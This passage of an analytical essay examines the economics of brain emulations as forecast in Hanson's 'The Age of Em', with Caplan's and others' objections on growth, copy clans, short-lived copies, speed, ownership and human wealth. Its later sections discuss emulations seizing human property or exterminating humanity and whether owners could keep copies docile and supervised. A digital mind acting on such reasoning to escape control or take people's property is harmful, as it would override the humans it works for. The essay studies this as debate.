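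Binder is writing about cheap AI, and emulations would need far more hardware. He assumes that a server with eight AI chips can replace over a hundred workers, while the 2026 memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips for one emulation. At his price of $425,000 per server, including its share of the data centre, one emulation would cost about $1 billion. That cost would take 29 years to fall to the $10,000 in the second row of the earlier table if computing per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. An accurate emulation could do any mental work its original could, which is an advantage over AI that can do only some jobs. But this advantage may not matter much at first, because Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people.

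Better production methods could raise the maximum growth rate. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder leaves out offices and other things that factories need only because people work there, and returns to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. His central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. He thinks this is about the fastest growth possible with methods people have already used.

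Energy is the tightest constraint. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and a solar power industry using today's technology takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a much lighter system of thin plastic panels that last only a year, with batteries made from iron ore. Such a system, including the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. So the energy supply doesn't rule out Hanson's figure, but the design uses solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. An economy of emulations would also need enormous numbers of computer chips, and Binder is less sure about chips and robots, whose supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

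Construction delays become much more damaging as growth speeds up. Suppose each dollar of capital produces b dollars of new capital a year, but the new capital takes L years to come into use. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = b·e^(−gL)

With a delay of six months and b = 1, the economy doubles about once a year. Making capital ten times as productive cuts the doubling time only to about three months. To double every month with the same delay, each dollar of capital would have to produce another dollar's worth every 16 hours, because the economy would grow 64-fold while a new factory was being built. Monthly doublings are therefore realistic only if most new equipment is in use within weeks. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which Binder cites as an example of best practice, took 168 days to build.

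Growth would also start slowly. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, because today's economy makes few robots and not enough machine tools. Davidson and Hadshar report in *The industrial explosion* (2025) that the number of the world's robots last doubled in six years, and they tentatively estimate that robots able to build more robots might double in about a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that a shortage of precision gears would currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year.

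Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the main arguments against such growth and finds that most are unlikely to be decisive. It still advises against high confidence that such growth will happen, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate or how severe the physical bottlenecks would be. On present evidence, a doubling time of around a year is a reasonable estimate for an economy that can make its workers cheaply. A doubling time of one month would require several further advances in manufacturing, though emulated engineers might well produce them.

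### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* that growth like this would soon undermine the rest of Hanson's analysis. He and Anders Sandberg had earlier argued that a well-automated industry could take Mercury apart and build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun. Copyable workers could provide the automation. Armstrong doubts that economists could still assume a society broadly continuous with today's if emulations could gain resources on that scale almost immediately.

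Commenters replied that supply and demand would still apply around a Dyson swarm, since resources would remain scarce. One asked why the job needed emulated people when much simpler robots might do. The answer in the thread was that simple robots would have trouble running factories and solving unexpected problems. Armstrong acknowledged that unforeseen friction would probably slow everything down.

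Hanson's own argument about slow projects is a stronger reply. He notes that if the economy doubles every month, a year-long trip to Mars has a ridiculous opportunity cost. Money invested on Earth would grow about 4,000-fold in that time, so investors would not fund space projects while growth on Earth continued.

The economy couldn't keep doubling every month for long. People now use about 18 terawatts of power, and Binder estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000, which is only 8.4 doublings more. If energy use grew in proportion to output, the economy would reach that limit in less than nine months, before the end of the year or two that Hanson expects the whole era to last. It would then have to get more out of each unit of energy, slow down or move into space. If the economy doubled once a year instead, it would have about eight years before it ran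 out of land. Investors would then forgo only one doubling during a year-long space trip, so they would have reason to start on space much earlier.

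## Copy clans, short-lived copies, speeds and cities

Most workers in this economy would be copies of very few people. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. In a talk about the book, he said most emulations would probably descend from a few hundred humans.

### Why a few originals get most of the work

Today the world's best contract lawyer can serve only so many clients, so the rest have to hire someone worse. Copying removes that limit.

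*Boost For Being Best*, at Overcoming Bias, estimates how much more productive the best person at a task is than others. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 billion people is about 6.4 standard deviations above the average. Hanson uses the spread of today's wages to convert this into productivity. By his estimate, the best person at a given task is four to five times as productive as the median person, just over 3% more productive than the second best, and 5% more productive than the third.

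Suppose the median lawyer drafts 100 contracts a year, the best drafts 450, and each copy costs $5,000 a year to run, as in the earlier wage example.

| | Contracts per year | Running cost per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Median lawyer | 100 | $50.00 |
| Third best | 429 | $11.67 |
| Second best | 437 | $11.44 |
| Best | 450 | $11.11 |

To match the best lawyer's price, a copy of the median lawyer would have to live on $1,111 a year, which wouldn't pay for its hardware. Even a copy of the second-best lawyer would have to live on about $4,850, which is also too little, so a 3% lead can win the whole market when pay is already at subsistence.

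The exact percentages are uncertain because wages reflect luck and bargaining as well as ability, and nobody has measured ability six standard deviations above the mean. Still, the gap between the best and the median is so large that employers would have no reason to copy an average lawyer. The gaps among the top few are small enough for other advantages to outweigh them.

Experience is one of those advantages. If the first emulated lawyers become 10% faster by working with emulated clients and colleagues, a rival who is 3% more talented but scanned later will struggle to get hired and gain the same experience. Hanson advises anyone who wants to found a large clan to be either very productive when the era starts or young and very promising. The first scans destroy the brain and favour people at the peak of their careers, while later ones favour young people, who learn better. In the book's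 chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects the top clans' share of jobs to grow slowly, partly because employers learn which clans suit which work.

The head start might not last, though. In *“Evicting” brain emulations* on Overcoming Bias, Carl Shulman expects competitors to train new workers at very high speeds, so that successive waves of better-trained copies would push older ones out of their jobs. At 1,000 times human speed, ten years of training takes less than four days. Early copies would keep their lead only where the useful experience comes from working with real clients and can't be gained in private training.

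One clan wouldn't take every job, partly because jobs vary. A lawyer who is 3% worse overall may be 5% better at shipping contracts. Copies of the same lawyer would also share blind spots. Suppose a lawyer checking a contract misses one serious mistake in ten. Three lawyers with unrelated blind spots would all miss the same mistake only once in 1,000, but three copies of one lawyer might all miss it nearly one time in ten. A careful firm would pay much more than 3% extra for a checker from another clan. Hanson expects teams to mix thinking styles for similar reasons. Caplan, at Econlib, doubts Hanson's forecast of faster innovation because the innovators would be so alike.

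Favouritism would also limit the largest clans. A manager would have even more reason to favour his own copies than to favour a cousin. According to a post at Overcoming Bias, firms and cities would therefore watch for clan nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

A few clans would probably dominate each occupation, as another Overcoming Bias post predicts. The total of 1,000 is much less certain, because it depends on how many kinds of job there are and how often the best worker differs from one job to another.

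### Clans and teams

Copies of the lawyer remember being the same person, so each knows a great deal about how the others think. Hanson expects them to trust each other more than relatives or identical twins do today. He therefore expects clans of copies to borrow money, negotiate wages, buy goods and accept legal liability as groups.

Clients would know each large clan by a single name, such as "John", and judge every copy by the clan's reputation. Suppose one John could gain $10,000 by cheating a client, and the clan would lose 1% of its work in the scandal. If the clan had 100,000 copies earning $5,000 a year each, it would lose $5 million a year. The clan would want to stop him, but he would bear almost none of the loss himself. A shared reputation therefore keeps copies honest only if the clan can catch and punish those who cheat.

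Hanson expects clans to want results to vary widely among trainees but very little among workers, because a clan can train one copy and then duplicate it. If a clan trains 100 copies in different ways, and their productivity has a standard deviation of 10%, the best will typically be about 25% above the average. The clan can then copy that one a million times. Cold Takes suggests solving problems the same way, by making hundreds of copies, letting each try a different approach, and keeping the most successful.

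Young copies could learn from the records of older copies in the same job, including whom they married and how those marriages turned out. In one of Scott Alexander's comic examples at Slate Star Codex, an emulation looks up how often copies of the woman he likes have agreed to a date with copies of him.

Copies who know how each other think may still have conflicting interests, such as wanting the same job or the same spouse. Hanson expects clans to discourage members from arguing or competing, and often to keep them from meeting at all. In his chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he describes emulations as identifying more with their particular team than with their own personality or abilities.

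Employers would often copy a whole team at once. If a lawyer makes a temporary copy to work with a client and only the original lawyer continues to the next day, the client will be annoyed that the original remembers nothing of what they agreed. Copying the client too, and ending or retiring both copies together, avoids this problem. In large labour markets, Hanson expects teams to start together, finish together and socialise mostly among themselves. Workers in small specialties would coordinate less.

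In a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson points out that a team's copies have to choose between a separate virtual neighbourhood and a shared one, where they may keep running into other versions of their friends. Caplan agrees that copying productive teams would help good firms displace bad ones quickly. But he expects emulations to be docile workers owned by humans, and sees no reason for such workers to form clans. The financial side of clans does depend on who owns the copies, but an owner could still benefit from the copies' mutual trust and shared training.

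### Copies that last an hour

A spur is a copy made for a short task and then ended or retired. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. They start at the beginning of a workday and finish by its end. Many last only about an hour of their own experience, because people need a break after an hour or two.

Spurs are attractive because an employer doesn't have to pay for their rest. In his talent estimate, Hanson assumes that emulations are most productive when they work 70 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so a permanent worker needs 2.4 hours of hardware time for each hour of work. A spur copied from a rested worker needs only one. This fits the book's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three.

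The employer loses whatever the spur would have learned. If an hour of hardware costs $1, keeping a permanent worker is worthwhile only when an hour's experience is worth more than the extra $1.40. Experience from routine work is rarely worth that much. When it is, the employer can keep one copy out of many.

Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. Each day the plumber splits into 1,000 copies, each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. The copies work 2,000 hours in total and the survivor rests for the other 22, so work makes up about 99% of the hours they run. In *Paradiso and Inferno in Robin Hanson's 'The Age of EM'*, Prisco (2016) quotes Hanson's conclusion that most emulations would remember "much recent leisure".

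Retiring a spur could cost little more than ending it. In a post at Computational Complexity (2016), Lance Fortnow describes Hanson's spurs as working for perhaps a few minutes and then retiring for a long time at low speed. At $1 per hour of human-speed thought, a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed costs 73 cents a month. If investments double every month, about $1 would pay for that indefinitely. An hour's work by a spur that then retires would therefore cost $2, less than the $2.40 for the same work by a permanent worker.

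Those figures leave out memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a slow emulation needs about as much memory as a fast one, so below some speed, slowing down further saves almost nothing. If memory costs 1% as much as running at human speed, the retiree's monthly bill rises to about $8, and it needs a fund of nearly $12. Slow investment growth would have a similar effect. If the economy doubled only once a year, a retiree would need almost $13 even without memory costs. In either case, employers would save a lot by ending spurs rather than retiring them.

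Retirement at that speed also isn't very long for the retiree. A month feels like 44 minutes, and the two years Hanson allows for the whole era feel like less than 18 hours.

Much therefore depends on whether copies accept being ended. Hanson expects spurs to see being ended much as evicted copies would, like a party they won't remember. He argues that competition selects for this view, not that it is philosophically correct.

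But someone can sincerely hold that view in the morning and feel differently an hour before the end, when only the spur has anything to lose. Fortnow suspects that Hanson expects more rationality from emulations than people usually show. Employers could, though, see how a few spurs behaved before making thousands more from the same saved state. The cost advantage of spurs follows from copying and the need for rest, but the claim that they would be calm about ending is a guess about psychology. If a clan's spurs refused to stop, it could still use as many as it could afford to retire.

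Spurs could also evaluate secret information. Suppose a president wants public support for a war but can't reveal the evidence. Copies of the president and a sceptical citizen go into a sealed computer, where the president's copy explains everything. The citizen's copy then sends out only a yes or no, and both copies end. The citizen learns whether the evidence would convince her without learning what it was. Hanson suggests similar uses in counselling, auditing and police work.

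### What speed costs and who buys it

A computer can run a brain model twice as fast by using twice as many processors, each handling half as many neurons. This works because neurons operate in parallel. A subjective hour of thought therefore costs about the same across a wide range of speeds.

*Scales*, another chapter of the book, estimates where that range ends. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a computer needs 10,000 switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation runs about a million times faster than a person. The chapter notes that expensive energy or cooling would lower this limit. The 2026 memo's limit for current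 chips is far lower, at about five times human speed.

If speed costs nothing extra per hour of thought, one fast mind is more efficient than several slow ones that would have to keep each other informed. A merger that needs 2,000 hours of drafting could go to 100 lawyers at human speed, who would have to check that their clauses agreed. One lawyer at 1,000 times human speed could draft it all in two hours, plus breaks, and would remember every clause. But she may be worse than a specialist at some parts.

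On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson gave about 1,000 times human speed as his best estimate for emulations, and in the book he allows a factor of four either way. He says in the book that the jobs of slower emulations would change before their careers ended. At 1,000 times human speed, a worker experiences about 83 years in the month the economy takes to double. If the economy took a year to double, 83 times human speed would give the same 83 years, so the estimate of typical speed is only as certain as the growth forecast.

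Colleagues would want to run at the same speed, because talking to someone eight times slower means waiting eight minutes for a one-minute answer. According to an Overcoming Bias post on fast bosses, speeds would clump at common standards for this reason, and in the book neighbouring standards are about a factor of eight apart. A slow worker could still join a fast meeting by moving temporarily to faster hardware.

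Managers would be among the fastest emulations. In a negotiation, a boss who runs eight times faster than the other party has eight minutes to think about each minute of the other's speech, which is an advantage. The post describes a scenario in which a single very fast boss fills the top thousand or more management jobs in a large firm and owns much of it. Subordinates would speed up for meetings and let the boss read their emotions directly, but the boss's emotions would stay hidden from them.

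Hanson concludes that speed would become a mark of rank, with each standard speed forming something like a social class. Fast minds would tend to be richer, win more arguments and hold the top jobs. But he also expects emulations to show off through clever speech more than fast speech, because speed is easy to buy. A temporary burst would probably impress nobody, and rank would depend more on the speed someone could afford all the time. The prediction that teammates would run at matching speeds follows directly from their need to talk to each other. The class system is less certain, because it depends on wealth, authority and speed staying correlated.

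Some of this speed would be wasteful. If both sides in a negotiation double their speed, both pay twice as much per hour and neither gains an advantage. Hanson lists overly fast emulations among the likely market failures of this economy.

### Signal delay, heat and the size of cities

Two people can talk comfortably in virtual reality if the delay in each exchange is shorter than their reaction time. A person's reaction time is around a tenth of a second, so for an emulation running N times faster it is 0.1/N seconds. A signal has to travel there and back, and it can't exceed the speed of light, c, so the greatest comfortable distance is

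d = c × 0.1 / (2N)

With c = 300,000 km per second and N = 1,000, d is 15 km, the figure Hanson gives. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, which would reduce d to 10 km. A mind in London running at N = 1,000 would wait at least 37 seconds of its own time for a signal to reach New York and return.

Fast emulations therefore have to keep their hardware close together. In a flat city, doubling everyone's speed halves the distance over which they can talk comfortably, so each has a quarter as many neighbours within reach. *Variations* predicts that typical speeds will fall slowly during the era, as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

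Today's cities stop growing partly because traffic gets worse. Emulations could meet virtually without moving their hardware, so Hanson expects most of them to live in a few enormous cities, or perhaps just one. Caplan objects that telecommuting hasn't made cities much larger, and that emulations would lose most of the social reasons to live near each other. His objection is a good one for slow emulations, which could talk easily across a continent. But signal delays would give emulations running at 1,000 times human speed a strong reason to live close together.

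Hanson gives another reason to expect concentration in a post on city sizes at Overcoming Bias. The largest city already holds 53% of the urban population in South Korea and 44% in Japan. He thinks such cities may have grown no larger because neighbouring nations don't want to lose their own city activity to them. He calls this weak evidence, and geography or government policy could also explain it.

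Heat makes it harder to pack computers close together, because each one has to shed the energy it uses. Hanson proposes cooling a city with branching pipes that fill about half of its volume. The pipes could bring in a slurry of ice and water and carry out water close to boiling. If half the slurry by weight is ice, each kilogram can remove nearly 600 kilojoules, including the heat that melts the ice.

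One emulation on the 2026 memo's 20,000 chips would give off about 14 megawatts of heat and need about 24 litres of this slurry every second. A million emulations would need more water than the Mississippi carries on average. Hanson assumes far more efficient hardware, including reversible computers, which save energy by not erasing information. With today's chips, owners would have to spread emulations out wherever they could find power and water, despite the resulting delays.

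### What changes at five times human speed

The table compares life at Hanson's typical speed with life at the memo's limit. It assumes a person 1.7 metres tall and follows the book's rule that a body should shrink in proportion to its owner's speed, so that its limbs move quickly enough for its owner.

| | 1,000 times human speed | 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of training take | under 4 days | 2 years |
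| A 50-year career takes | 18 days | 10 years |
| One month feels like | 83 years | 5 months |
| Comfortable distance for talking | 15 km | 3,000 km |
| A 15-minute drive feels like | 10 days | 75 minutes |
| Height of a physical body | 1.7 mm | 34 cm |

Clans and spurs would hardly change, because they depend on copying and the cost of rest. Early copies would have a bigger advantage, since a rival would need two years to finish ten years of training. If the economy still doubled every month, it would double 24 times before the training ended, and the job might no longer exist by then. Clans would probably choose short courses, or originals who already knew the work.

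The main reason for dense cities, avoiding communication delays, would no longer apply. Emulations running at five times human speed could work with anyone within 3,000 km, so owners could put the hardware wherever electricity and cooling were cheap. A few large cities might still form around factories.

Speed would also be a weaker mark of rank. A boss at five times human speed would have an advantage over a worker at human speed, but the range would be too narrow for a series of classes each eight times faster than the last. At these speeds, biological people could follow a meeting of emulations with some patience, and might even manage one. At 1,000 times human speed, a person who took a minute to reply would keep the emulations waiting for what felt to them like nearly 17 hours.

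## Who owns the copies, and what happens to biological humans

Supply and demand set the price of an emulation's work, but they don't determine who gets the money. Hanson said in the io9 interview that supply and demand can't show whether emulations would be slaves or autonomous citizens. A copy of the lawyer might own itself, owe a lender for its hardware, or belong to someone else. The answer also matters to biological people, because most of them would have to live on what they own once copies had taken their jobs.

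### Free, indebted and owned copies

The earlier invented example had a subsistence wage of $5,000 a year. Wear, energy and upkeep took $4,000 of that, and the other $1,000 was the return on the copy's hardware. The table shows who gets the rest of a copy's yearly earnings after those three costs.

| | Wage of $20,000 | Wage of $5,500 | Wage of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free copy that owns its hardware | Copy gets $16,000 | Copy gets $1,500 | Copy gets $1,000 |
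| Copy in debt for its hardware | Copy gets $15,000, lender $1,000 | Copy gets $500, lender $1,000 | Lender gets $1,000 |
| Copy as property | Owner gets $16,000 | Owner gets $1,500 | Owner gets $1,000 |

A free copy keeps whatever it gains by working harder or finding a better job, and a debtor has nearly the same incentives. In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes debtors as mostly free to choose their job, location and living arrangements as long as they pay. Sometimes the lender takes a percentage of income instead, which weakens the incentive to earn more.

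An owned copy gains nothing from extra effort unless its owner offers a reward or threatens a punishment. Historically, slave owners who couldn't watch their slaves closely often let them control the details of their work and keep some of the income. Some of those slaves eventually bought their freedom.

Each arrangement can turn into another. An indebted emulation can become a slave if the law lets lenders seize borrowers who default, as some past societies did. An owner can also sell a slave its freedom on credit, perhaps to its clan, which replaces slavery with debt. A free worker who can't change jobs is also close to being a slave, and an emulation might be in that position if only its employer had hardware that could run it.

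Hanson concludes that for most jobs "debt should be good enough". At a wage of $20,000, owning a copy brings in $15,000 a year more than lending to it. At $5,500 the difference is $500, and guarding the copy could easily cost more than that. At a subsistence wage there is no difference.

But low wages remove only the profit an owner would make by keeping a worker's pay. An owner could still profit by getting more work out of each copy, for instance by cancelling the extra leisure that Hanson's best workers enjoy, which would add 3 to 10% to their working time. A 3% lead can win a whole market, so the extra work could matter a great deal, but so could a 3% loss from poor motivation. And Hanson accepts that if the law allowed slavery, copies of just one enslaved emulation could fill every job where slavery was more efficient.

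### Caplan's case for docile slaves

Caplan (2016) argues that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality:

1. Most people wouldn't see emulations as human, and neither would the law.
2. People would at first control which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, slavery would be an option.
3. The only selfish reason not to enslave workers is poor information about what they can do, especially if employers can select docile ones.
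4. Copying provides that information. An owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and punish every later copy that does less.
5. Human control would last, because kindness would cost more as the economy grew, and docile copies wouldn't organise a rebellion.

Owners would want docile copies, he adds at Econlib (2016), because they wouldn't have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience.

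Caplan's main example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution and built a bomb quickly. He admits at Econlib (2016) that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was usually unproductive, but says the camps were mainly meant to crush enemies. In his view, slave owners often offered rewards because they didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of the workers. Caplan argues that someone who owned identical copies would know exactly how much to demand.

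In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't motivated by pain. In another post, *Oarsman Pay Parable*, he notes that slaves in skilled trades, cities and households were beaten less and paid more than field slaves, arguably because their work was more complex. He also found that docility correlates with neuroticism, which tends to make people less productive.

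His historical evidence is weaker. He puts slaves at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the US South, but by 1860 about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved. Bradley Hansen objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some statements in the review were wrong and others open to dispute.

Hanson also points out, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that because the first scans are destructive, the people scanned must either expect decent treatment as emulations or be killed against their will. This is a good reason to expect decent terms for the first copies, though a promise of such terms means little if no court will enforce it. The argument is weaker for the next group, because Hanson expects them to be promising young children, who could hardly negotiate.

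How much an owner knows about what emulations are doing depends on their job and their speed. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that an owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them unsupervised for years of their own time. A day is nearly three years for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, but only five days at five times human speed, so Caplan's scenario is more plausible if emulations run slowly.

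Spurs, the short-lived copies that would do most of the work, also support Caplan's case. An employer who starts thousands of hour-long copies from one saved state can learn precisely what each can do, and needn't worry about losing the loyalty of a worker who is about to end. Hanson's argument is stronger for a copy who manages a law firm for years, because that copy's output is hard to measure and it has many chances for sabotage.

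The disagreement affects much of *The Age of Em*. Caplan checked claims from five random pages and judged Hanson 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counts 12 disagreements among 19 usable claims, or 63%, and attributes half of the 12 to Caplan's belief that emulations would be "robot-like". Caplan's smaller complaints are that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed through history and uses "conservative" in a confusing way. He is also not reassured by Hanson's reminder that most humans and animals have always lived near subsistence.

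### Stolen copies

Theft could turn a free emulation into property even if the law forbade it. A thief could torture a stolen copy for its secrets or make it compete with the original for work. Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illegal copies secretly enslaved.

Thieves would gain most by stealing copies with rare skills. They would still pay for hardware, but they would avoid the cost of training. In the earlier example of an expensive legal specialty, a thief saves $20,000 a year per copy if honest firms employ ten copies, but $20 if they employ 10,000.

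In 1994, Hanson suggested that uploads might protect themselves by living in bodies with "skulls" that self-destruct if someone breaks in, and by not travelling as data without strong encryption. He later added operating systems that engineers can mathematically prove secure, and designs that limit what each part of a computer can do. Emulations would also learn to suspect that any unusual situation was a simulation, making it harder to trick a copy into giving up secrets.

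When a skull self-destructs, its owner loses only the memories since the last backup, but the backups are also worth stealing. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a backup at least every five minutes of their own time, so each would have many to protect. Some emulations would avoid the risk of theft by letting anyone copy them.

Early emulations would be harder to steal because of their size. The 2026 memo's central estimate is two petabytes, which would take more than 18 days to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would then need 20,000 AI chips to run the emulation.

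### Losing wages and getting richer

Biological people could lose their wages and still get richer, because they would initially own nearly everything emulations need, including land, factories and computers. Hanson argued in 1994 that most people would gain if they held diverse assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, and if a large part of emulations' wages went to repaying those loans. The law would have to allow such loans and let lenders refuse anyone whose copies had deliberately defaulted. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects biological people's share of total wealth to fall while the amount they own rises fast.

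Suppose two people have just lost jobs that paid $50,000 a year, all of which they spent. One has $200,000 in diversified funds and the other has nothing. Each needs $50,000, adjusted for inflation, at the end of every year.

| | Saver, if investments double each year | Saver, if investments grow 5% a year | Person with no savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $350,000 | $160,000 | $50,000 short |
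| After 3 years | $1.25 million | $74,000 | $150,000 short |
| After 5 years | $4.85 million | Nothing left | $250,000 short |

In the first column, the saver is 24 times as rich after five years, but the economy has grown 32-fold, so the saver's share of it has fallen by about a quarter.

Savings last indefinitely if they are at least yearly spending divided by the rate of return. Someone who spends $50,000 a year would need $1 million if investments grow by 5% a year, but only $50,000 if they double each year. If they double every month, as in Hanson's scenario, about $4,200 would be enough. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the economy's growth rate. If that meant a return of 10%, the saver would need $500,000.

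Binder expects the first doubling of an automated economy to take several years, so savers who lost their wages early could run out of money just before the boom. Not every fund would grow as fast as the economy, either, since much of the gain might go to new or private firms.

Economic growth, however fast, does not help people who start with no assets. Hanson told io9 that these people might or might not get charity from other humans, and that emulations might mainly offer them a chance to become emulations themselves. Some might work as servants, whom the rich would keep as status symbols. Government support could prevent destitution, and Epoch AI makes the same point about people whose wages fall because of AI.

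Caplan objects to Hanson's description of biological people as "marginalized". He writes at Econlib that if biological people own most of the world's wealth, emulations dominate them no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. That is true of people as a group, but Hanson says that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so without some redistribution a small minority could get most of the gains.

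### Savings, insurance and taxes on copies

Hanson's simplest proposal is for people to hold less of their wealth in future wages, which would lose value. In 1994 he advised readers to save more, buy mutual funds and property, and look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. With such a trade, a young worker without savings could own part of the economy before any emulation arrived.

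His second proposal is insurance. Overcoming Bias' *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* describes how it could work:

1. Define the event, for example the share of adults in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, by a set date.
2. Put a diversified fund aside and split each share into two certificates. One becomes the full share if the event happens, and the other does if it doesn't.
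3. Sell the first kind to workers and the second to investors who are willing to bear the risk.

The two certificates together are always worth one share, so nobody has to trust an insurance company to survive the crisis. If a share costs $100 and the workers' certificate costs $10, investors pay $90 for the other and make a profit if the event never happens. Workers would replace their certificates with ones with later dates as the date approached.

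Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk of displacement would cost about $300 a year. The policy would pay out one year's wages, which would support the worker indefinitely if investments then doubled every year. If they grew by 5% a year, the worker would need $600,000, and the insurance would cost $6,000 a year. The policy might also never pay out if displacement happened slowly, over 15 years. Hanson says he has yet to persuade anyone to pursue the plan.

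Taxes on copies would help people who hadn't saved or insured themselves. In the earlier example, a $1,000 tax on each emulated lawyer leaves about 278,000 of them in work and raises $278 million a year. If that were divided equally among the 1,000 human lawyers they replaced, each would get $278,000, nearly three times their old salary. Hanson notes that, if each copy is counted separately, this would be a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. Like a cap on copying, the tax would fail if the copies worked in another country. He also warns that especially heavy taxes could turn uploads against humans.

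### Would emulations take human property?

Saving, insurance and taxes all depend on emulations continuing to respect human property. Caplan argues that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing it, the chance would be about 40% per human year. If the chance per generation is p, the chance over n generations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.005, the risk reaches 40% after about 100 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, a year contains 40 generations of 25 years, so the risk is 18% over one year and 33% over a two-year era. At five times human speed, it is only about 0.1% a year. The 0.5% is invented, and the formula assumes that danger depends on how much time emulations experience. Some of the danger would depend on calendar time, because weapons and robots still take time to build.

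Caplan expects the risk per generation to rise. At Econlib he predicts that human-like emulations would soon have a separate identity and few human friends. They would vastly outnumber biological people, who would live off investments and contribute nothing. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks owners would choose docile copies. In his view, either emulations are robot-like and safe, or they are human-like and probably do terrible things to the first humans they meet.

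In 1994, Hanson argued that social ties and the fear of being targeted next help keep one group from attacking another. In his example, short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He added that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves and segregated classes have often rebelled. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, trade with them through the same institutions, and not be treated as property. His book also compares biological humans to retirees, whom workers don't rob, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on.

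The comparison with height is weak. Tall people do useful work, live at the same speed as short people, and don't own most of the world. Height also has no natural dividing line, whereas a clear line separates emulations from biological people, so emulations could rob every biological person without counting any emulation among the victims. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would find it difficult to be friends with biological people, who would miss 11 months of emulation politics during eight hours of sleep. Biological people would have to rely on other emulations to defend their property.

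The comparison with retirees is better, because emulations also expect to retire, slow down and live on savings. A working emulation that helped to rob humans would set a precedent for robbing its own future self. This precedent wouldn't deter a spur with an hour to live, but it should matter to clans that plan for their older members.

The temptation to seize human wealth also depends on how much humans own. If they hold 90% of all wealth, seizing it makes emulations ten times richer. If they hold 5%, emulations gain only about 5%. An economy that doubles every year would grow that much in 27 days, so a revolution that stopped production for a month would lose more than it gained. If Hanson is right that the human share falls, the danger should be greatest early on, when emulations are fewest and still remember human friends and relatives. If emulations own nothing, as Caplan expects, the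 temptation never fades, and humans are safe only as long as emulations stay docile.

Emulations could also rob humans without violence. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* objects that very smart uploads should be able to find a way to take all of humans' investment income. A parliament elected mostly by emulations could take that income through a tax.

Hanson says he offered only "a reasonable hope" of a peaceful retirement. After debating Hanson in October 2016, Caplan reported at Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant to say "at most" 30%. Even as an upper limit, that is a very high risk, and diversified savings would not reduce it.

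### Consciousness and legal standing

Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious. If he is right, owning them harms nobody and a world of docile copies would be wonderful for biological people, but if he is wrong, that world would contain slavery on an enormous scale. *Scientific American* treats the question as unsettled and gives the chance that uploads would be unconscious as a reason not to upload. Hanson says he makes no philosophical claims, but his book says so little about the lives of biological people that Caplan thinks he quietly assumes emulations are as human as anyone.

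People's treatment of emulations might depend more on how the emulations seemed to them. Hanson expects emulations to be articulate enough to convince most people that they act like creatures who can feel. He offered to bet $10,000 that people surveyed about such characters would say they wanted to avoid hurting them. Caplan declined at Econlib, saying that survey answers wouldn't predict behaviour. He offered instead to bet that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States wouldn't extend its constitutional ban on slavery to AIs.

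Emulations' legal standing matters to the economics even if nobody settles whether they are conscious. An emulation that can't sign a contract can't borrow money or own its hardware, so it would be property by default. Caplan's bet leaves out small countries, and that omission could matter a great deal if Hanson is right about the advantage of welcoming emulations early.

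## Many competing powers or a single one

A small country that welcomed emulations early might dominate all the others. Hanson expects such a country to get very rich without taking over the world. Much of his economics depends on this, because a single world power could limit the copying of emulations or set their wages as it liked.

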